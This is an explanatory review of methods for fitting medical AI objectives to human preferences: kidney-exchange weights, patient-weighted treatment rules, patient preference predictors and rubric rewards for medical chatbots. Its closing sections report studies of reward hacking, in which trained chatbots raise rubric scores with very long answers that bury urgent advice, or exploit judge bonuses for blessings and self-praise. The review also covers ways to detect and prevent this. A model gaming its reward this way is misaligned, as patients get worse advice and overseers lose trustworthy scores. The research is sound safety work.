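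The researchers turned these attributes into eight fictional patients and asked another 289 workers to choose between every possible pair. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the 8,092 answers, with the top patient's score set to 1:

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
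| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The chance of choosing one patient over another is that patient's score divided by the sum of the two patients' scores, so the model predicts that people will choose the first patient over the second 81% of the time (1/1.236). Freedman and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean saving the first is more than four times as important. The workers had also never compared one life with two, so the researchers used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then the set of that size with the highest total score.

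They tested it in 20 simulations of five years each. The standard and adapted algorithms both matched about 62% of patients. The standard one treated all eight patient types alike, but the adapted one matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all of this difference occurred in pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB, because the other pairs nearly always found a match anyway.

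The researchers then replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993, and the results hardly changed. Only the order of the weights matters when they are used just to break ties. The lung score is much more sensitive to their exact size, because a few points for distance can cancel out a few for urgency. Tie-breaking is therefore a safer use for rough survey weights, as long as the order is right.

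### Drawing on the full range of views

A single set of scores always favours the same type of patient, even though some workers disagreed. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), Freedman used the same answers to estimate the distribution of preferences across the population. Each time a new patient-donor pair joined the simulated exchange, the algorithm drew a set of weights at random from this distribution and used it to rank the possible recipients of that donor's kidney, so it applied common views more often than rare ones.

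Freedman measured success by where each recipient stood in the ranking drawn for their donor, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). The median rank was 3.24 for the new method, 3.66 for a single set of scores and 4.06 for an algorithm that ignored patients' characteristics. All three matched about 62% of patients. Part of the new method's advantage comes from the test itself, because only that method was designed to satisfy the rankings the test used. Two identical patients could also get different priority under the new method, depending on which weights the algorithm randomly drew. Some people would see this as a fair way to share influence, and others as arbitrary treatment of the patients.

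### Who answered

Both kidney-exchange studies used responses from the same 289 online workers, who earned $1 each and took seven minutes on average. The workers were 19 to 70 years old, with an average age of 37, so hardly any were as old as the patients they ranked near the bottom. They answered each question only once, although people often change their answers to difficult kidney comparisons when asked again.

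They also lacked medical information. A worker who passed over the patient with skin cancer in remission may have assumed that he would die soon, an assumption a doctor could have corrected. The low scores for heavy drinkers are harder to interpret because they combine two motives. Some workers may have thought that a new kidney would fail sooner in a heavy drinker, and others that he had brought the illness on himself. Evidence about transplant survival should change the first group's answers but not the second's, and many people would not want an algorithm to act on blame.

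Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using these weights in a real exchange. They wanted patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to take part first, and experts to advise on questions such as the outlook for someone whose cancer is in remission. They also doubted that medical training helps anyone judge how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

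## Objectives fitted to one patient

A developer could give each patient a separate objective when patients are not competing for the same organ or budget. Learning that objective is difficult because one person has limited time or ability to tell a computer what they want. Some researchers estimate a weight in the objective from a short questionnaire, some try to predict what an unconscious patient would have wanted, and others build a reward model from a conversation.

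### A weight from a questionnaire

Drugs that prevent seizures can also make people drowsy or slow their thinking. A student in a city might accept a higher risk of seizures, and give up driving, in return for a clear head. Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, use this example to introduce a method that weights a treatment's outcomes by the patient's own priorities. Their utility formula is:

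$$U = w \times F + (1 - w) \times S, \qquad w = \Phi(H)$$

*F* measures how well the treatment works, and *S* measures how well the patient tolerates it. Higher scores are better for both. *H* is a hidden number that stands for the patient's preference. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns *H* into a weight between 0 and 1. An *H* of 0 gives a weight of 0.5, and an *H* of 1 gives 0.84.

Suppose drug A scores 0.8 for efficacy and 0.3 for tolerability, and drug B scores 0.6 and 0.7. For a patient who puts a weight of 0.7 on efficacy and 0.3 on tolerability, A is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65 and B is worth 0.63, so she should take A. With a weight of 0.5 on each, A is worth 0.55 and B is worth 0.65. The drugs tie when the efficacy weight is two-thirds, so an estimate of her weight leads to the right drug if it falls on the same side of two-thirds as the true value. But if her true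 weight is 0.7, underestimating it by 0.04 is enough to give her the wrong drug.

Nobody asks the patient for *w*. Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021), in *Precision Medicine*, a set of lecture slides, point out that patients could not choose such a number without special training. They answer simple questions about treatment instead, and the analyst works back to *H*. For a yes-or-no question, the model is:

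$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_0 + \alpha_1 H)}}$$

Here α<sub>0</sub> reflects how readily people agree in general, and α<sub>1</sub> how much the answer depends on preference. Some questions are far more useful than others. On one of the ten questions in Zhong and Wang's simulated questionnaire, patients with an *H* of −1 say yes 16% of the time and those with an *H* of 1 say yes 99% of the time. On another, the figures are 56% and 64%, so the analyst learns almost nothing from the answer.

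The answers rank patients from those who worry most about side effects to those who care most about efficacy, but they don't show where in that ranking a weight of 0.5 belongs. The analyst sets this by assuming a distribution for *H*, and if that distribution is centred on zero, a typical patient gets a weight of 0.5 even if typical patients care far more about efficacy. Which drug comes out ahead also depends on how outcomes are scored. If the analyst had measured efficacy from 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 1, drug A would score higher at a weight of 0.5, by 1.35 to 1.25. Discrete choice experiments avoid both problems because respondents trade specific amounts of one outcome for specific amounts of another.

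Butler, Laber and colleagues (2018) developed the formula in *Incorporating Patient Preferences into Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules* for a single choice between two treatments. They applied it to a trial of antipsychotic drugs in which patients had answered ten questions about their attitudes to medication. According to Kosorok and colleagues, newer drugs tended to look better for symptoms and an older one, perphenazine, for side effects, while recommendations that combined the two outcomes fell somewhere in between.

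Zhong and Wang extend the method to several stages of treatment, more than two treatments, and questions with more than two answers. Others had already worked on sequences of treatments, including Butler in a doctoral thesis, *Using Patient Preferences to Estimate Optimal Treatment Strategies for Competing Outcomes* (2016), and Zitovsky (2023), who ran simulations modelled on trials for back pain and schizophrenia. In Zhong and Wang's version, patients fill in a new questionnaire at each stage. The computer looks for the rule that gives the highest utility at the last stage, then works backwards, choosing each earlier treatment assuming that the best available treatment will follow. The rule for each stage is a decision tree, which might split patients by age and then by a blood test.

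The method needs four assumptions:

1. The outcome on record is the one the patient would have had if the rule had assigned the same treatment.
2. Nothing missing from the data influenced both the doctor's choice of treatment and the outcome.
3. Every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment.
4. Among patients with the same records and questionnaire answers, the hidden preference is unrelated to which treatment they received or how well each would work.

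The first three are standard whenever researchers estimate treatment effects from records. The fourth can fail under ordinary conditions, such as when patients who dread side effects skip doses and the questionnaire only partly measures their dread. The drug will then work less well for the people who wanted it least.

All of Zhong and Wang's evidence comes from simulation. With 1,000 simulated patients and a single choice between two treatments, their method found the best treatment for 96.6% of patients, compared with 77.3% for Butler's method. The true rule in that test was a decision tree, which gave their method an advantage. In a harder test with two stages and three treatments at each, their method chose the best treatment at both stages for 90% to 92% of patients when the true rule was a tree and 82% to 83% when it was not. Random choice would be right at both stages for 11% of patients.

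These tests also leave out the case that matters most here, in which the best treatment depends on the patient's preferences. In the one-stage simulations, the researchers set the outcomes so that it depended only on patients' characteristics. The trees also sort patients by characteristics and, at the second stage, by how well the first had gone. Two patients with identical records would therefore get the same drug in a one-stage test, even if one had a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.5. Butler's older design is better for fitting an objective to one person, because it uses each patient's estimated weight to compare treatments and so could give these two patients different drugs.

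### Patients who cannot answer

A patient in a coma can't answer questions, so doctors usually turn to a *surrogate*, often a partner or adult child. The surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard ethicists call *substituted judgement*. To test surrogates, researchers describe an imaginary illness to a patient who is still well enough to answer, and ask the surrogate to predict the reply. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers, mostly about treatments needed to keep the patient alive.

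*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* found that surrogates were right about patients' wishes 68% of the time, and that discussing those wishes beforehand made no significant difference. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, reports that such discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which found a median accuracy of 71% (range 33% to 100%), includes a study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed preferences were considerably more accurate.

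Even these figures can overstate how well surrogates predict patients' wishes. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patient-surrogate pairs imagined that the patient had suffered a stroke. Surrogates predicted with 96% accuracy whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so always guessing yes would have been 97.5% accurate. Surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused.

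The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*, which would predict what an incapacitated patient would want from the answers of survey respondents of similar age, sex and background. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first one built with machine learning. Its developers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in a medical record, and a third added details of the person's preferences. The best model was right 70.6% of the time, and all three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners. How good that accuracy is again depends on how many participants wanted the treatment.

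A *personalised* predictor would learn from the patient's own words. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues defend their proposal to train a language model on material such as emails, health records, questionnaires and interviews. They have not yet finished and tested a prototype. As a sign of what is possible, they cite researchers who interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and built an AI simulation of each person. The simulations reproduced people's answers to a social survey about 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

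Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most surrogates manage. It would be if the simulation gave the patient's answer 85% of the time, as surrogates do 68% of the time. But the 85% is relative to how often people repeat their own answers. If people repeat 80% of them, a simulation that does 85% as well is right 68% of the time, the same as surrogates.

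How a model learns from a person's answers may matter as much as how many it gets. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 examples of one person's choices between kidney patients and asked them to predict others. The examples helped little or not at all. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices was 82% accurate, so the language models failed to use information the examples contained. Those models were only given the examples in a prompt, while Earp and colleagues propose further training, which might work better.

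### Whether an accurate prediction respects the patient

The proposal for a personalised predictor drew at least 16 published responses, many of them about autonomy. One objection, which applies mainly to predictors that use group statistics, is that they judge a patient by her group instead of her own views. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (2020) gives the hypothetical example of a strongly religious patient in a coma. The system infers that she wants to be kept alive whatever the circumstances because 97% of other strongly religious people do. It would be wrong about three in every 100 such patients, on a matter of life and death. Personalised prediction is meant to answer this objection by drawing on what the patient herself said and wrote.

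Some critics think her own words are still not enough. They hold that autonomy means deciding for one's own reasons, and that a prediction can be correct without anybody understanding those reasons. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who helped build the Swiss predictor, argue that understanding them takes a relationship with the person and knowledge of their story. Earp and colleagues reply that if a patient would refuse treatment in a coma with little chance of recovery, knowing that helps even if nobody knows why. They add that a language model could point to evidence, such as an email in which a man wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to live like that.

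That reply is much stronger for a tool that informs a family than for one that replaces it. Relatives can read the email, remember the week he wrote it and judge whether he meant it. They can't judge a model's fluent after-the-fact explanation this way, and the reasons it gives may have had no influence on the prediction.

Researchers must also decide whether to predict a patient's choice or his deeper values. Suppose a patient wants to live but would refuse a life-saving drip because he is terrified of needles. Earp and colleagues want a predictor to follow his deeper values and recommend the drip. This seems right, but researchers usually test a predictor against what people say they would choose, so they would mark this recommendation wrong. They have no separate record of people's deeper values to test it against.

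Other critics worry that relatives may find it hard to go against a numerical prediction. Earp and colleagues would make the tool optional and leave the decision with people. A reviewer of their paper objected that families might feel obliged to use even an optional tool. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea, but a major theme was that surrogates should decide how to use the prediction. Some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care. The five who did not support the idea would not use the tool, because they based decisions on what was best for the patient. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that predictors could also help with best-interest decisions.

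Persuading people to write down their wishes while they are well would be simpler, but Earp and colleagues argue that decades of effort have had limited success. They cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead influences decisions at the end of life. Two of their critics suggested combining the approaches by having the predictor draft an advance directive for the person to correct. This is the most attractive use of the technology because the patient can still say that the draft is wrong.

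### A reward model from a conversation

Correcting a draft can also change what a person thinks. Blair and colleagues designed their reward models with this in mind, on the theory that people work out their preferences as they go. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The computer sorts examples of an AI agent's behaviour into groups and shows the user a typical one from each.
2. The user says whether each is acceptable and why.
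3. A language model guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others. The user explains whether these matter, and starts again if the discussion has changed their mind.
4. The language model finds the new example it is least sure about and asks the user to judge it.
5. The whole conversation becomes the prompt for a language model that judges any further behaviour on the user's behalf.

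None of the tasks was medical. In one study, 21 people at a Canadian university judged whether a character gathering apples on a grid was respectful to its neighbours. In the other, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Each participant then labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers used some of these labels to test the models:

| Method | Apple-gathering | Self-driving car |
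|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Same approach without the reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network for each person, 30 examples each | 59% | 79% |
| One neural network for everyone | 48% | 77% |

The apple figures average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful behaviour, so guessing would score 50%. People disagreed a lot about respect, and there the dialogue, using only four examples, beat a personal neural network that used 30. They agreed more about car crashes, where both kinds of network did much better than the dialogue. A clinic that can collect 30 clear choices from a patient may not need the dialogue.

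Participants labelled the test scenarios after the conversation, and several said the language model's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. Part of the gain from reflection may therefore come from giving the model a record of changes the conversation caused. This is harmless if the suggestions drew attention to something people really cared about, but the accuracy figures can't show whether they did.

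The same worry arises in the nearest medical equivalent, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), which asked 15 people to train an AI agent to represent them in decisions about future care. Participants agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time. Kenny Choo, one of the researchers, told Asia Research News in *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* that he would not treat this as a measure of success, because people may have just gone along with the agent. In about 12% of cases, the agent opposed a participant's first choice and the participant then accepted its reasoning, which would alarm medical staff if a human surrogate did the same to a patient.

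NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project in Singapore that builds on this prototype, has patients work through medical scenarios. The system is meant to show which values led to each suggestion and point out where a patient's answers conflict. This would at least make it easier for patients to notice when a suggestion doesn't reflect their own views.

### Asking again when illness changes the answer

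The dialogues took 16 minutes on average in the apple study and 18 in the car study, and the longest took 35 minutes. Answering ten questions is quicker, but Zhong and Wang's patients would have to do it at every stage. Using old emails takes none of the patient's time, but it takes away some of her privacy, and Earp and colleagues want people to give permission for this while they are still able to. More questions don't always help. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, which used simulated patients, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, and then levelled off.

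Kosorok and colleagues describe a method that infers the weight for each type of patient from what clinicians prescribed, without asking the patient anything. It assumes that the clinicians were trying to do what each patient wanted and often succeeded. Not asking patients saves time, but the method has every problem with revealed preferences.

A patient can easily repeat a short questionnaire. If the student who gave up driving moved to a suburb and needed a car, new answers would raise the weight on seizure control. But adding up utility across stages becomes awkward when the weights change. Suppose the only drug for the second stage scores 0.9 for efficacy and 0.2 for tolerability. It is worth 0.55 to a patient who gives efficacy a weight of 0.5, and 0.76 if a frightening first stage has raised that weight to 0.8. Zhong and Wang's method would credit the first treatment with the extra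 0.21, although the second drug's effects on her are the same. In an extreme case, a system could score higher by changing what patients want than by treating them.

A conversation also has an advantage: it records reasons. If the student chose a clear head because of her exams, a system that kept the transcript could ask her again after they ended. It could not tell from a weight of 0.3 alone that her preference depended on the exams. Blair and colleagues held only one session with each person, so nobody knows how long the resulting reward models would stay accurate.

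Clinicians often cannot ask a patient who has lost capacity again what she wants. Earp and colleagues aim to predict what she wanted when she was last able to decide, and note that a model could include messages from recent weeks, whereas an advance directive may be years old. However, seriously ill people often change their minds about care. If a patient wrote thousands of emails in good health and very few after her diagnosis, the model would mostly reflect what she wanted before she became ill.

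Checking its predictions is harder still. A patient who dies can't confirm that the decision was right, and one who recovers may have been changed by the illness. Earp and colleagues propose studying people who are close to losing capacity, and comparing a model's predictions with what they say shortly before they lose it and, if possible, after they regain it. That could work for a slow decline such as dementia, but it would help much less with sudden brain injury, the case examined in *Patient preference predictors revisited*. There, families have to decide under time pressure, and the patient may never have thought about living with the result.

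## Reward models for medical chatbots

Developers can't hold a 16-minute conversation with each of a chatbot's millions of users before training it, so most build one scorer for everybody. They either fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers or use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. With a rubric, developers usually prompt an existing language model, called a *judge*, to decide which criteria an answer meets, and then add up the points.

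They then train the chatbot to score well. In a common method, the chatbot writes several answers to each question, often eight. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Only differences within the group matter, so if all eight answers fail to tell a man with chest pain to call an ambulance, the criterion about ambulances has no effect on training for that question, however many points it carries.

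### HealthBench

The best-known medical rubrics come from HealthBench, a test that Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations between a chatbot and a member of the public or a clinician. A group of 262 physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should avoid. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 acts as the judge. The score for an answer is:

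$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{total points for the criteria it meets}}{\text{total of all the positive points}}$$

Suppose a woman writes that her father has had crushing chest pain for 20 minutes, and the rubric has three criteria:

- tells her to call an ambulance now (+8);
- explains what to do until it arrives (+5);
- suggests that she drive him to hospital herself (−6).

The chatbot tells her to call an ambulance, adds that driving him might be quicker, and says nothing about the wait. It meets the first and third criteria, so it earns 8 − 6 = 2 of 13 possible points, or 15%.

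Small changes to the formula affect what a chatbot learns. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of training with rubrics, raises negative totals to zero, so adding further harmful advice to an answer that already scores zero does not lower the score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead awards points for each fault an answer avoids. Under this formula, the same answer scores 8 of 19, or 42%, and an empty reply scores 6 of 19.

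HealthBench has two subsets that researchers often report separately. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 difficult conversations, on which the best models scored 32% in 2025. HealthBench Consensus uses only 34 criteria that several physicians approved, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral. A later test, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), its scoring adjusts for answer length because automated judges can give longer answers better marks.

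Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements on the consensus criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Much of their agreement could arise by chance, because physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. Two people marking at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases.

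Little of the disagreement between physicians arises because some mark more strictly than others. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in marks and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%. Physicians disagreed more often when the conversation lacked details that somebody could have asked for, but not when the medical evidence was uncertain. Fuller conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, though missing details explained only about 3% of the variation.

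GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) notes that in another medical test, MedHELM, a jury of language models agreed with clinicians slightly more closely (0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement) than clinicians agreed with each other (0.43). Matching physicians is a low standard for questions on which they disagree, and on criteria about emergency referrals they disagreed in 25.8% of cases.

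### From tests to training rewards

HealthBench was a test, but its rubric-based scoring can also be used as a reward. In 2025 Gunjal and colleagues trained language models directly on rubric scores, which they called Rubrics as Rewards. Lyu and colleagues object that the medical version of this approach concentrated on exam-style questions and did not draw on physicians' experience.

A simpler approach is to train a model to imitate good answers. Lyu and colleagues tried this with 3,000 HealthBench questions and 9,000 answers that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had written to satisfy the rubrics. Scores on those questions rose from 41% to about 52%, but scores on 2,000 other questions showed no lasting improvement.

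Their alternative, ClinAlign, started with the 7,034 pairs of answers on which three physicians had voted. GPT-5.1 received each question, both answers and the majority's choice, and drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. One physician suggested corrections and another checked them, repeating this until both agreed. This took one round for 75.3% of the rubrics and never more than three. The work took 111 physicians 632.2 hours and cost $15,172.80. Each rubric therefore cost about $2 and received about five minutes of work, split between at least two physicians, which leaves little time for close scrutiny.

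Because physicians could not do this for every new question, the researchers grouped similar criteria and worked with physicians to condense them into 119 principles. They sorted the principles by the urgency of the case, the type of uncertainty, the user's expertise and the task. One principle, for possible emergencies, is to explain calmly how serious the case might be and give the next steps in order. GPT-5.1 selects the principles that fit a new question and turns them into criteria. The researchers used this method to produce rubrics for another 16,872 questions.

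They first tested each kind of rubric on a small model, Qwen3-4B:

| Criteria used in training | HealthBench Hard | Full HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.2% | 40.6% |
| Machine drafts | 21.2% | 46.9% |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9% | 51.0% |
| Criteria generated from principles | 24.4% | 51.1% |
| Principles, with the extra questions | 27.2% | 52.9% |

The HealthBench Hard score of a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, rose from 15.0% to 33.4%. OpenAI's o3, a much larger model from 2025, scored 31.6%.

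The physicians' revisions added only 1.7 points on HealthBench Hard. This understates what the physicians contributed, because the drafts already drew on their votes. But on a separate test of safety and ethics, the model trained on unrevised drafts scored higher (85.3%) than the one trained on revised drafts (81.7%), so it is hard to argue that the revisions made the model safer.

A medical chatbot can score highly even if physicians write none of the criteria used to train it. In *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) had experts help choose the dimensions of quality, but used language models to generate the questions, detailed criteria and marks. They then fitted a separate reward model with a Bradley-Terry-type formula to rank good answers above middling ones, and middling ones above poor ones,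 on each dimension. The chatbot they trained with it scored 44.7% on HealthBench Hard, well above ClinAlign.

### Twenty-nine reusable criteria

Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) condensed physicians' criteria much further in *Health-SCORE*. They used software to group the HealthBench criteria for tasks involving health data by meaning, then refined the groups with expert help into 29 general criteria. For each question, a language model rates how relevant each criterion is, and the judge applies only the most relevant, about 11 or 12 on average.

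An 8-billion-parameter model scored 34.5% on unseen health-data conversations when the researchers trained it with only the criteria relevant to each question, but 5.1% when they applied all 29 criteria to every question. Training the same model with criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question gave 32.1%, and training it with a single general instruction to be helpful gave 27.8%. The researchers scored all these models with the physicians' original rubrics.

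One example shows a real improvement. A user asked for a tidy clinical note about a child with an ear infection. The original model added signs of infection that nobody had reported, such as a bulging eardrum. The trained model included only what the user had provided, and the score rose from −0.25 to 0.82.

Yang and colleagues report the effort their work required, but not its monetary cost. Two experts worked for several weeks, compared with 262 physicians over 11 months for HealthBench. But the two experts started from criteria those physicians had already written, so a team in a field without such criteria could not expect the same reduction in effort.

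The condensed version also loses the physicians' weights. Yang and colleagues counted every selected criterion equally in training, so a chatbot loses no more reward for harmful advice than for failing to suggest a follow-up. Some criteria also make little sense out of context. One rewards an answer for providing "a combination therapy", which suits some infections and cancers but would be a mistake for a patient who needs only one drug. Avoiding that mistake depends on the language model that decides when the criterion is relevant.

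### Standards for answers, not trade-offs between outcomes

These projects mostly elicited clinicians' standards for a good answer. The 8 points for advising an ambulance call reflect how seriously an answer falls short without that advice. The rubric can't be used to calculate how many needless ambulance trips are worth making to catch one more heart attack.

The criterion still involves a trade-off, which the physician settled when writing it. Suppose a 35-year-old has mild chest tightness after moving furniture, and a 1% chance of a serious heart problem. Whether she should go to an emergency department depends on her decision threshold. If the rubric gives 8 points for sending her, the chatbot will learn to send everyone like her, including people who would much rather watch their symptoms at home than spend the night in a waiting room. Borgohain and Mariathas note that HealthBench's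 developers listed differences in risk tolerance among the reasons physicians disagreed. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about values, which a single set of points hides.

A rubric could leave more of this to the patient. A criterion might reward the chatbot for asking what she most wants to avoid and for giving advice that fits her answer. The rubric format allows this, since seeking context is one of HealthBench's seven themes, but none of Health-SCORE's 29 criteria mentions a patient's goals or preferences.

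### When experts and patients rate the same answers

Patients can also judge answers directly, and their ratings may point the other way from clinicians'. Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, selected 50 questions with reference answers from US government health websites and 50 from an online consultation service. Language models answered the questions themselves or rewrote the existing answers in simpler language. Medical experts rated accuracy, style and precision, while patients rated trust, ease of understanding and emotional tone. Neither group knew who or what had written each answer. The table gives some of the average ratings, from 1 to 5:

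| Answer | Accuracy (experts) | Trust (patients) | Ease of understanding (patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health website, original | 5.00 | 2.50 | 2.10 |
| Health website, rewritten by GPT-5 | 4.00 | 4.50 | 4.40 |
| Consultation, physician's original | 5.00 | 4.60 | 4.70 |
| Consultation, rewritten by GPT-5 | 3.00 | 4.95 | 4.98 |

A reward model trained on the experts' ratings would score the originals higher than the rewrites, and one trained on the patients' ratings would reverse that order. Training only on the patients' ratings would be risky, because patients could trust a clear, warm answer that contained a mistake. If only the experts' ratings were used, the model would reward website text that patients found hard to understand.

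The study is weak evidence of how large the gap is. Patients saw about 30 questions, and Barone and colleagues do not give the number of raters in either group. The experts' figures suggest that there were two experts. One rewrite has an average accuracy of 3.00 with a standard deviation of 2.83, which on a five-point scale requires exactly two ratings, a 1 and a 5, so the experts apparently disagreed completely about it. Another entry in the same table, an average of 4.00 with the same standard deviation, is impossible on this scale. The two groups also rated different qualities, so they may not have disagreed at all. An answer can be clear to a patient and still be inaccurate.

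Barone and colleagues also cite research in which cancer patients rated chatbots' answers as more empathetic than physicians'. Lyu and colleagues did not train ClinAlign on the original users' choices, although those users were the people who had asked for help.

### Higher scores, worse advice

Even a rubric that captures clinicians' standards well can fail as a training target, because a model can keep raising its score in ways that no longer improve its answers. This is called *over-optimisation*, or reward hacking.

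When a rubric adds up points, an answer that omits the most important advice can easily outscore one that includes it. Suppose a rubric gives 8 points for calling an ambulance and 1 point each for ten smaller items, such as mentioning cholesterol or suggesting a follow-up appointment. An answer that says only "call an ambulance" scores 8 of 18, or 44%. An answer that covers all ten smaller items but never mentions an ambulance scores 10 of 18, or 56%.

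*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* documents the same problem in practice. After the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, its score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria, which resemble those used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Two other language models, which compared the answers without a rubric, also favoured the original model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all.

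The trained model's answers were four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it produced almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

Before training the model, the researchers edited its answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, and recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Training on this reward would therefore encourage the model to mention more relevant items, but give it almost no incentive to get the main decision right.

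Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish between mistakes by the judge and gaps in the rubric. To study the judge's mistakes, they trained a model on medical questions with either a weak or a strong judge, and had three more capable language models check the marks. The share of newly awarded criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Typical mistakes were accepting half of a two-part requirement, giving credit for something the answer only implied, and accepting a related topic in place of the specific point.

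A better judge solved only part of the problem. The three checkers favoured the strong-judge model over the untrained one on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but favoured the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

One likely reason that scores rose while the advice got worse is that rubrics mostly reward an answer for including things. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight in the training rubrics and 76.1% in HealthBench. Listing facts that a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way an answer could mislead someone. ClinAlign may share this weakness, because it instructed GPT-5.1 to write criteria in positive form. Its training usually stopped within 20 steps, compared with 300 in *Scoring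 Higher, Answering Worse*, so the model had less opportunity to exploit the rubric. But the 33.4% on HealthBench Hard alone can't show that ClinAlign's advice improved, because that benchmark uses the same kind of criteria.

### Detecting it during training

The training score doesn't show when a model starts getting worse, because it keeps rising. With the weak judge, Mahmoud and colleagues' model reached its best HealthBench result at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but the judge's scores didn't reveal the decline.

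The researchers propose a check that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being given them. When the gap stops shrinking, useful learning has stopped too. In all four of their main training runs, two medical and two scientific, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the best score from the three checkers.

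In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested detection of reward hacking by making the judge give a bonus for a particular feature, such as certain words, a blessing for the user or praise for the answer itself. In the medical runs, the model began exploiting the bonus for blessings at about step 68, for certain words at step 91 and for self-praise at step 460. Training with an unaltered judge raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the judge that rewarded self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

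They then built an AI agent to search the training records for the point at which exploitation began. The agent could compare early answers with late ones, but they did not tell it which flaw they had planted. It found the start in all six runs where exploitation occurred, three medical and three on general instructions. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the three medical runs. Real judges have several flaws at once, which would make the agent's task harder.

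### Remedies

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping criteria so that an answer earns a group's points only if it meets all of them. A specified failure, such as delaying urgent care, also cancels the group's points. If the three chest-pain criteria formed one group, the answer that suggested driving would score zero instead of 15%. With this method, the consensus score was 36.8 instead of 26.0, still far below the untrained model's 54.1, and the ordinary score rose to 35.0. A language model did the scoring. The researchers attribute the shortfall to a trade-off, since the untrained model gave cautious answers that left out much of what the rubrics asked for.

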